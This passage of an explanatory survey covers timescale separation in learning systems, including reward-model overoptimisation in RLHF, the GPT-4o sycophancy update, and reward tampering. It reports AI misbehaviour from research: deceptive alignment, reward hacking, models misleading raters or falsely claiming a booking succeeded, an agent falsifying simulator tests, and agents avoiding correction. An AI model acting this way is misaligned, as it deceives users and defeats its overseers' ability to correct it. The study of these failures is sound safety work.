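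"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" (2025) reported that a network with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, achieved nearly perfect results on very hard Sudoku puzzles and on finding the shortest path through 30-by-30 mazes. The paper also reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI, a test in which a program has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. It credited the network's design, which it said was inspired by slow and fast rhythms in the brain.

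ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then checked the claim on puzzles that are not public. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) gives a score of 32%, which it calls impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder second version of the test. It also includes experiments that removed or changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI score |
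|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 percentage points, without any tuning |
| Use more or fewer steps than two for each module | Worse |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | 13 points better |
| Allow eight passes through the network instead of one | About twice as high |
| Train only on the 400 puzzle tasks used in the evaluation | 31% instead of 41% |

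Refinement happens in a third loop, outside both modules. The network completes a pass, feeds its internal state back in and runs again, and during training it is corrected after every pass. When tested on a single pass, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass. The loop therefore helped more by improving training than by adding computation when the network answers.

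Since HRM also used more computing power than the transformer, the two modules may not explain even the remaining 5 points. In the tested version, L took only two steps for each step of H. If each step halved L's distance from rest, a quarter of that distance would remain when H updated, so this version may not have separated the two speeds by much. The experiments covered only ARC-AGI, and the modules may matter more for Sudoku and mazes.

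A later model supports the same conclusion. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards, repeatedly refines its answers with a single network of about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### When training removes the gap

HIRO and HRM fix the ratio in advance. If training can adjust it, the gap between the two timescales may disappear. In the *option-critic* method, the program learns several workers and when each should hand back control. Nachum and colleagues note that such methods often end up with workers that stop after every step, or with one worker that runs for the whole episode. The ratio then falls to one, or becomes so large that the manager makes only one decision. Researchers usually add a penalty to prevent this.

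Gao (2026), in *Attention is just another name for coupling?*, reports the same problem in a small language model. The model had a slow internal state to carry information across many *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At each token the state kept a fraction d of its old content, with d learned in training, so its memory lasted roughly 1/(1 − d) tokens. A memory of 64 tokens needs a d of about 0.98. During training the memory shrank to about two tokens (a d of 0.5), and the slow state duplicated what the fast part already did. Gao mentions this in one paragraph and shows no data for it.

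The redesigned model computes the slow state as the average over a block of P tokens (Gao used P = 4). Each token receives information from blocks that are already complete, so the slow input can change only once every P tokens, however the parameters change during training.

This fixes the ratio but cannot make the slow state useful. Information from the slow state reaches the fast part through a gate that starts closed, and training opened it by less than 1% of its full range. The model's prediction error was 2.231 with the connection and 2.238 without it, a difference within the usual variation between runs. Gao trained each version only once, on a very small collection of text with few long-range patterns, so a larger model might use the slow state more.

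It can also matter which part learns slowly. In *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021) trained a network of many small modules to navigate a grid world. An attention mechanism selected the relevant modules at each moment. The modules learned quickly from short stretches of experience, and the attention mechanism learned slowly from stretches four times as long. This needed less experience than training everything at one speed, and swapping the two speeds worked much worse.

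In robots, the hardware often sets the ratio. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, described such a system when it announced its Helix model in February 2025. A network with 7 billion parameters interprets camera images and instructions seven to nine times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second, a ratio of 22 to 29. The slow network sends the fast one a list of numbers, whereas HIRO's manager sends a position to reach. Both Helix networks learn what these numbers mean as they train together to imitate human operators. The numbers are always slightly out of date on the real robot, so Figure built a matching delay into the training.

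### Slow training that produces a fast learner

A hierarchy can also arise without anyone designing a manager and a worker. In a 2018 example, Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on many versions of a gambling problem in which each lever pays out with a different unknown probability. The network's inputs included its previous choice and the reward for it. Training adjusted the network's parameters slowly, over many games.

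After its parameters were frozen, the network was given new games. It still tried the levers and settled on the one that gave more reward. The slow algorithm had produced a fast one, which learned through changes in the network's internal activity. The two algorithms could also work differently. In a task with two successive choices, the slow algorithm only reinforced actions that had led to reward, whereas the trained network behaved as if it planned ahead with a model of the task.

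A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* objected that this is "extremely basic RL theory". If a program cannot observe which lever is best, a good policy has to depend on what has happened so far, which is all that learning means here. The objection makes the result less surprising, but the trained network still contains a learning process that nobody programmed.

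Such a process suits the games it was trained on. *Meta-learned models of cognition* draws on proofs that this kind of training can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, which make the best use of evidence given what is likely beforehand, as determined here by the training games. If the best lever never changed during training, soon ceasing to check the others is a good strategy, but it loses money in a casino that swaps the levers every hour.

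In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered what could happen if the slow training algorithm, which they call the *base optimiser*, produces a network that itself searches among options for the one that best meets some objective. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. The base optimiser rewards behaviour, so it favours any internal objective that leads to good behaviour in training. That objective can differ from the one the designers intended and lead to different behaviour outside training.

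An engineer can read the reactor jacket's target and correct it. A mesa-optimiser's target exists only as a pattern in its parameters, so the slow loop can change it but can't set it directly. The mesa-optimiser's objective can therefore differ from the slow loop's even if nobody tampers with either.

Wang and colleagues' network does not show such a difference, since it pursued the reward it was trained on. Lauro Langosco and colleagues came closer in 2022 with a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the trained program still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. This doesn't establish that the program searched among options for the best way to reach an objective, as a mesa-optimiser would.

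### Does a wider gap make a mismatch more dangerous?

Human evolution is the usual example of a slow process that produced a fast learner. Natural selection favoured a strong appetite for salt because it helped people survive and have children when salt was hard to find. People now learn within days where to buy salty snacks, and many eat enough of them to damage their health. Any genetic correction would take many generations.

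On this view, much of the danger comes from the wide gap between the two loops' timescales. Suppose circumstances change so that a learner's aim causes a loss of one unit a day at first, and the slow loop then corrects the mismatch with a time constant of τo days. The total loss is τo units, which is 10 units if the time constant is 10 days and 365,000 if it is a thousand years. If the learner can do something irreversible in the meantime, the correction comes too late to matter.

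The same reasoning suggests that a small gap between the two timescales is fairly safe. Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain also contains a slow and a fast learner, with dopamine driving the slow one. If the slow learner adjusts over days, it should respond soon after the fast one's habits stop earning reward, and people do relearn skills when their surroundings change. The fast learner also exists because it succeeded at earning the slow one's reward, so a large mismatch between them should not last.

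In 2023, the researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution is a poor guide to AI because a human brain learns for decades between genetic changes and can pass on almost none of its learning through the genes. Gradient descent updates a network after every batch of examples and changes the same parameters that store what the network has learned. This argument applies while training continues. If a developer freezes a network and releases it, the slow loop stops, and a mismatch can last until the next round of training.

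Others doubt that AI will have an evolution-like outer loop. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, from the inner algorithm it edits, such as a program that plays Pac-Man. The essay argues that people are more likely to write the learning algorithm of an advanced AI themselves than to find it by blind search. But one algorithm can also create another without blind search. Writing in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) describes how Oh and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning, with results that matched the state of the art.

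Frequent correction also helps only if the slow loop can detect the mismatch, and a fast learner may influence what the slow loop detects. Someone who avoids casinos never has the wins that might make gambling attractive. This protects a good habit, but a learner with a harmful aim could also avoid correction by staying out of situations that would expose that aim. The critic trained on a fixed log has a similar problem.

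Hubinger and colleagues call an extreme version of this *deceptive alignment*. A mesa-optimiser that understood it was in training could behave as its designers wished to stop training from changing its own objective. The slow loop would then find nothing to correct, however often it ran, much like VA headquarters reviewing Phoenix's figures.

A slow loop can have an advantage if its measurement is hard to influence. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats markets and natural selection as a slow source of truth for faster systems that rely on proxies. A company's managers can steer by monthly sales figures that mislead them for years. Bankruptcy comes much later, but it depends on whether the company can pay its debts, which optimistic sales figures don't change.

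## A language model trained against a learned reward model

A company that trains a chatbot wants answers that people prefer, but nobody can read the millions of answers that training produces. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses a fast proxy for slow human judgement. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and engineers train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

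P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, a rater should prefer A 73% of the time, and if the lead is two points, 88% of the time. The language model, which is the policy, answers many questions, and training makes its high-scoring answers more likely.

### Three loops and who controls them

| Loop | What changes | Typical interval | Who controls it |
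|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | The policy | Minutes | The training program, with settings that engineers choose |
| Refresh of the reward model | The proxy | A week or more | Engineers decide when, and raters supply the judgements |
| Revision of the guidelines | The written description of a good answer | Months to years | The company's management |

According to Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models, each update of the largest model took about five and a half minutes, and a training run lasted 200 to 400 updates, or 18 to 37 hours. Raters supplied new comparisons in weekly batches. A year earlier, Anthropic had described refreshing both the reward model and the policy weekly. Current schedules may differ. OpenAI first published its guidelines, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised them several times since.

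The policy thus gets hundreds of updates against the same reward model, a far larger ratio than Skogestad's rule requires. Extra time does no harm in the reactor because the jacket controller stops adjusting when the jacket reaches its target. The policy has no target score, and a higher score always counts as better, so it keeps changing for as long as the reward model stays fixed.

The policy only writes text, so unlike some agents, it cannot edit the code that scores it. But it does affect the next reward model, because raters compare answers that the policy wrote. If the policy has stopped giving short answers, the new comparisons contain little evidence about whether people would have liked short ones.

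### Overoptimisation between refreshes

A reward model is most accurate on answers like those the raters compared. If the longer answer was usually the better one, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy can then raise its score with very long answers to simple questions. In this form of gaming, called *overoptimisation*, quality and score rise together at first, but later quality falls while the score keeps rising.

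*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can move before this happens, using *KL divergence* as the distance. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since the start of training, averaged over the answers the trained model writes. A KL divergence of 7.4 means that the model's answers have become about 1,600 times more likely, as a geometric average.

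Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues used them to train smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

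true reward = d (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The starting model's score counts as zero. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| d | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The peak lies where the slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero, which gives d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always e, or about 2.7, times as far. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when the policy was not restrained, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If quality peaks after 1,000 steps, training has therefore undone the whole improvement by about step 2,700. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so it does not reveal the decline.

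Larger reward models had a smaller β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak in true reward from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 it learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but it peaked at almost the same KL.

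Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different faults in the proxy. Random errors in its scores waste part of the optimisation at any distance, which lowers α. The β term mostly reflects answers unlike any in the training data, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold.

The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for the first few steps. It also describes only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the mistakes real raters make about what they want or the chance that a capable policy manipulates them. The models in this experiment were too weak to manipulate raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. With those methods, correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimisation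 and may have made it worse.

### Holding the policy near its starting point

Engineers can slow the fast loop with a *KL penalty*. The policy then maximises

score − λ ln(probability now / probability at the start)

so an answer has to earn any increase in its probability. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point more. With λ = 0.5, the best policy makes that answer 7.4 times likelier than the other. With λ = 0.1, it makes it 22,000 times likelier.

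In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty limited that distance without raising the true reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Later experiments disagree about how much the penalty helps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the rewards came from a language model that did not reason step by step, and penalties with λ from 0.001 to 0.1 all left similar reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the penalty helped more. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to follow instructions, and another model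 compared their answers with reference answers. The largest model's answers won 44% of comparisons without a penalty and 53% with one. The researchers had searched for the best penalty for each model and stopped training early, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results.

The source of the reward also matters. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. One version received its reward from a fixed rule that checked the answer, and another from a small language model that judged the answer using the correct one as a reference.

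| Restraint during training | Correct answers, rule as reward | Correct answers, model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With no restraint, the judge's scores rose sharply while almost all the answers became wrong. In a similar run, a smaller model had learned to inflate its scores by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty prevented most of the damage, but it did not help when a rule checked the answers. Consistent with this, Ackermann and colleagues report that several developers have recently dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

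*Gradient regularisation*, the last row of the table, discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its parameters would change the score a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model's errors often form narrow peaks in the score, whereas real quality varies more gradually. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, and the method could steer a policy towards a broad region of wrong answers. The figures in the table come from single runs, though the methods ranked in the same order on the judge's scores in three runs with a smaller model.

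In another version of the penalty, the program periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, much as DQN refreshes its target network. On a summarisation task, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model, one of four tested, from 62% to 78%. It also helped two of the others and made almost no difference to the fourth. In theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as with one fixed reference and a proportionally weaker penalty. But weakening the penalty did not produce the same improvement, so the gain came from the course of training and not just from the extra freedom that a weaker penalty allows.

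A penalty can do harm when the starting model is flawed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a task in which an automatic check accepted both honest solutions and hacks. In one setting, training without a penalty left the policy with fewer hacks than the starting model's accepted answers contained. A strong penalty removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more general objection that the penalty limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but does not repair the proxy.

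### How much distance the data can support

The distance a policy can safely cover depends on how many comparisons went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the relation from a simple model of choice. Each possible answer has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the policy tries to pick a good one. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy has no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given question, the expected gain is at most

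σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further than the logarithm allows brings no further gain even in this idealised case, and with a real reward model it risks overoptimisation.

Because a logarithm grows slowly, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, roughly doubles the useful distance and raises the possible gain by about 40%, taking p = 1 for simplicity. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best gain grew with √(ln M) as predicted, and the curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the data support slow growth better than they support the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Their theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, so it does not cover a refresh, which collects comparisons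 of the latest policy's answers.

### Refreshing the reward model

Gao and colleagues extended their law to refreshes on paper. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same. Then

true reward = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four stages raise the best true reward from 1.36 to 5.44, because each new reward model allows the same gain. The researchers did not test this and expected it to fail beyond some number of stages.

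Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using small models and a gold model in place of humans. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. With a single round, the true score collapsed once KL passed about 200 and ended below its starting level. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained whatever they tried.

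The two choices that mattered most were which comparisons to train each reward model on and where to start each policy. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones, partly because there were more of them. A sample from all rounds that kept the total constant did less well. Starting each policy from the original model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover, because they had already overoptimised and their answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones. The formula for k stages assumes that policies continue from the previous round and that each stage stops near its peak. These runs did not ensure that stages stopped there, so shorter rounds might have done better.

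The refresh interval should therefore depend on how far the policy has moved. A week may be too long for a policy that moves quickly and unnecessarily short for one under a strong penalty. Wolf and colleagues also found that the distributions of proxy and gold scores drifted apart again at large distances in every round, even the later ones in which the averages agreed quite well.

### When slow correction is enough

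Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, has described a condition under which periodic retraining is enough. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, and what matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If a chatbot holds 100,000 conversations between rounds of retraining and can waste at most £1 in each, it can lose at most £100,000 before somebody corrects it. If it can also approve one irreversible payment of £1 billion, it can lose that money before the next round.

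Christiano makes this exact with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before new data can take effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to lose at most a constant times

ρ k √T

compared with a system that always acts as people want. The worst possible loss is ρT, so this is a share of k/√T, leaving out the constant. With k = 1,000, the share is 10% after a hundred million decisions and 1% after ten billion. The policy may get worse whenever circumstances change, but the cost of each adjustment is limited and the average improves.

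The argument assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was. Its mathematical guarantee covers only convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. A system that could quickly corrupt its own training would also fail the low-stakes condition, however small its other decisions were. Small decisions can still add up to a disaster if people cannot understand them well enough to judge them.

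*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which nobody ever corrects the objective. In its example, an agent runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass, both of which require competence.

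They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two reference points. The higher one is the value of an untrained agent, which achieves nothing. The lower is the value of a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal. To keep such an agent above the threshold V, the designer must supply at least

D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the largest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far V lies above the value w of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and for small w it is roughly V log₂(1/w).

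How demanding this is depends heavily on the numbers. With V = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the exact formula requires about 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, and Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, so a large company could collect enough. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the software example, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first choices were unattainable.

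The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. In practice they are often related, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most of them. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, and the paper argues that the requirement can stay just as large. This version still treats the values of different groups as unrelated.

The paper also proves Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information the designer supplies, some combination of a proxy and a limit on the agent's capability does better than the untrained agent, provided that luck alone can make one untrained agent better than another. The proof uses a KL penalty as the limit. It shows that a suitable limit exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and a limited agent also achieves less.

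Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective, while Marklund and colleagues assume a flawed one that never changes. RLHF falls between these cases because its objective is flawed but people revise it occasionally. Marklund and colleagues call continual revision a promising remedy but leave open when it would work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. A week after the release, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

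The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. It believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were one of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, so the account does not show how much of the effect they caused.

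Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy, although flattery was against its written guidelines for the model. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing, which was whether users liked the answers at the time.

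OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It also said that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. A few days of flattery were low-stakes in Christiano's sense for most users, but might not have been for someone the model encouraged to stop taking a medicine. Improving the model's average behaviour later would not undo any harm to that person.

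### Models that influence their raters

Human raters can be persuaded, so a policy trained on their approval may learn to influence their judgement instead of improving its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, people approved of more answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. Although nobody had asked it to mislead, the model had learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that were harder to check.

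In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on users' own ratings. Another language model played the users, who asked for personal advice or help with bookings, for example. The training produced a booking assistant that claimed success when a booking had failed, and an adviser that told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and treated everyone else normally, so a check of a few dozen random conversations could easily have missed the problem.

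Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using other models to filter out harmful conversations. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The experiments used simulated users, who may be easier to influence than real ones, and deliberately included some who rewarded bad advice. The results show that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

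Giving a convincing wrong answer is gaming, since the rater's standards haven't changed. If months of flattery lead a user to expect agreement and to mark down honest criticism, the policy has changed the user's standards, which is closer to tampering. In both cases, refreshing the reward model more often adds more judgements with the same error, as monthly reviews of Phoenix's waiting lists would have done. It helps to use a measurement that the policy has less opportunity to influence. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried this in 2025 by showing raters the simulated consequences of a model's advice before asking them to rate it. Training on these ratings served users' actual goals better than training on ratings based on first impressions.

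### Models that judge their own answers

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so some researchers have the policy supply its own rewards. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had trained on a small set of human-written examples. The model wrote several answers to each question and scored them out of five using written criteria. The researchers paired the best answer to each question with the worst and trained the next model on these pairs. That model then wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

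The judge stays fixed within a round, so there are still two speeds. Each refresh makes the latest policy the new judge, as DQN copies its current network to its target network. The refresh no longer adds any outside information, whereas DQN still received the game's score.

The model's reported win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model picks the better answer, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Its judging also improved, with agreement with human rankings rising from 79% to 82%. But its average answer grew from about 1,100 to 2,550 characters over the same two rounds, and language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so the increase in wins overstates the improvement by an unknown amount.

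Tianhao Wu and colleagues addressed both the model's judging and the length of its answers in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They also had the model assess its own judgements, and when two answers had similar scores, they preferred the shorter one. On a version of the test that corrects for length, the score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 23% to 39%. However, the same network makes the judgements and assesses them, so it can make the same errors in both.

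Such errors can accumulate over longer training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues had a model answer each maths problem many times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, since the most common answer is often right. After enough training, accuracy suddenly collapsed because the model had learned to give the same answer to every problem. Its answers then always agreed with the majority, so it received the maximum reward and nothing inside the loop could have detected the failure.

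One of their remedies restores the timescale separation by using an earlier, frozen copy of the model to supply the majority answers. The policy then cannot raise its reward by changing its own votes, and training remained stable for longer. They also avoided the collapse by stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. *CREAM* (2024) compares how the current model and the previous round's model rank the answers, and gives less weight to preferences on which they disagree, because these are more likely to be noise.

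An older copy of the reward model can expose errors that have appeared since it was made, but not errors that were there from the start. If the first reward model already scored long answers too highly, every frozen copy of it will too, so comparing the copies won't reveal the bias. Finding it requires a held-out evaluation, such as a few hundred answers that people have rated and that are never used for training.

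## Agents that can change their own reward

An agent that runs commands and edits files can sometimes access the program that computes its score, unlike a chatbot that only writes text. Its designers may not know that it has this access. For example, a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A program trained to play that game could in principle use the bug to set its own score.

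In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out when an agent has an incentive to change its own reward and how a designer might remove that incentive.

### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

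reward = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended values are θ_d = 1 and θ_r = −1, but the program starts by mistake with θ_d = −1 and θ_r = 1, so it rewards the agent for rocks. Each number is stored on a square of the grid and switches between −1 and 1 when the agent stands on that square. A user stands on another square and resets both numbers to their intended values when the agent passes.

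A standard reinforcement learner maximises whatever reward it receives. In this game it does so through *reward function tampering*, setting both numbers to 1 and then collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks, it receives 3 at every step, while the intended reward is −1.

In a second version, the numbers are correct and the agent can't change them, but the reward program counts the diamonds in the agent's camera picture, which covers four squares. The agent can add fake diamonds to the picture, as if taping small photographs to the lens. It earns the most reward by covering the whole view with fakes and walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues call this *input tampering*. The Phoenix schedulers did the same when they entered false dates without changing the 14-day rule.

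*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one case, which resembles input tampering, an agent in a video game sought out drugs that made its character hallucinate, and the hallucinations were mistaken for success. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so they show that such behaviour can happen but not how often it does.

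### Finding incentives in a diagram

To find such incentives before building anything, Everitt and colleagues draw a *causal influence diagram*. It shows the agent's actions, its rewards and the relevant parts of the world, with an arrow from each item to whatever it can directly affect. In the first version of the game, two routes lead from an action to a later reward:

- action → positions of the stones → reward
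- action → θ_d and θ_r → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the upper route. In the camera version, the unwanted route runs from the action to the lens, then to the picture, and finally to the reward.

However capable an agent is, it can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards. Such a path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. For example, if the program already gave the maximum reward in every situation, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

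The method depends on the designer drawing every arrow that belongs in the diagram. Someone who didn't know about the Super Mario bug would leave out the arrow from the player's moves to the score, and would wrongly conclude from the diagram that tampering was impossible.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Write S_t for the situation at time t and Θ_t for the reward settings in force then. At time k, the standard agent plans to maximise

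Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

summed over all later times t. Because Θ_t appears in the sum, changing the settings can raise it. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different rule for programs that can rewrite their own code. They should maximise

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

which scores every future situation by the settings in force now. The agent can no longer gain by making a later reward program more generous.

Suppose the settings still favour rocks and the agent considers switching θ_d to 1. After the switch, it would collect the diamond as well as the rocks. Under the present settings, that is worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step, compared with 2 for the rocks alone, so the agent leaves θ_d unchanged.

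The same calculation makes the agent avoid the user, because after a correction it would collect only the diamond, which scores −1 under the present settings. It walks around the user and gathers rocks instead, for an intended reward of −2, even worse than the standard agent's. The new rule removes the incentive to inflate the reward but creates an incentive to protect a faulty reward function from correction.

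In the diagram, this incentive follows a longer path. Today's action affects tomorrow's settings, which determine tomorrow's action, which moves the stones that are scored under today's settings. Everitt and colleagues cut this path by making the agent plan as if it would always act on today's settings, even though it will act on whatever settings it has later. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. On this grid the user stands on the agent's direct route, so the agent receives the correction and collects the diamond. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep collecting rocks until the user came to it.

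Such an agent can waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and then having to push them out after a correction. It also does nothing to protect a correct reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more. Earlier analyses they cite suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to its settings. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

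In two other designs, the agent learns what the user wants. One treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The other uses the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The table compares all five agents on the same grid, which has one diamond and two rocks.

| How the agent plans | What it does | Intended reward per step |
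|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything | −1 |
| Uses the present settings and allows for later changes in its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks | −2 |
| Uses the present settings and ignores later changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 |
| Learns the intended reward from the user | Goes to the user first, then collects the diamond | 1 |
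| Predicts what the user would have chosen | Collects the diamond | 1 |

The learning designs can prepare for a correction, but they also have faults. An agent seeking information might forcibly interrogate the user. If the designer wrongly describes how corrections relate to the user's wishes, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

The remedies also assume that the reward settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents can read these settings, an agent may want to change its own settings to appear more cooperative.

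### When the camera is wrong

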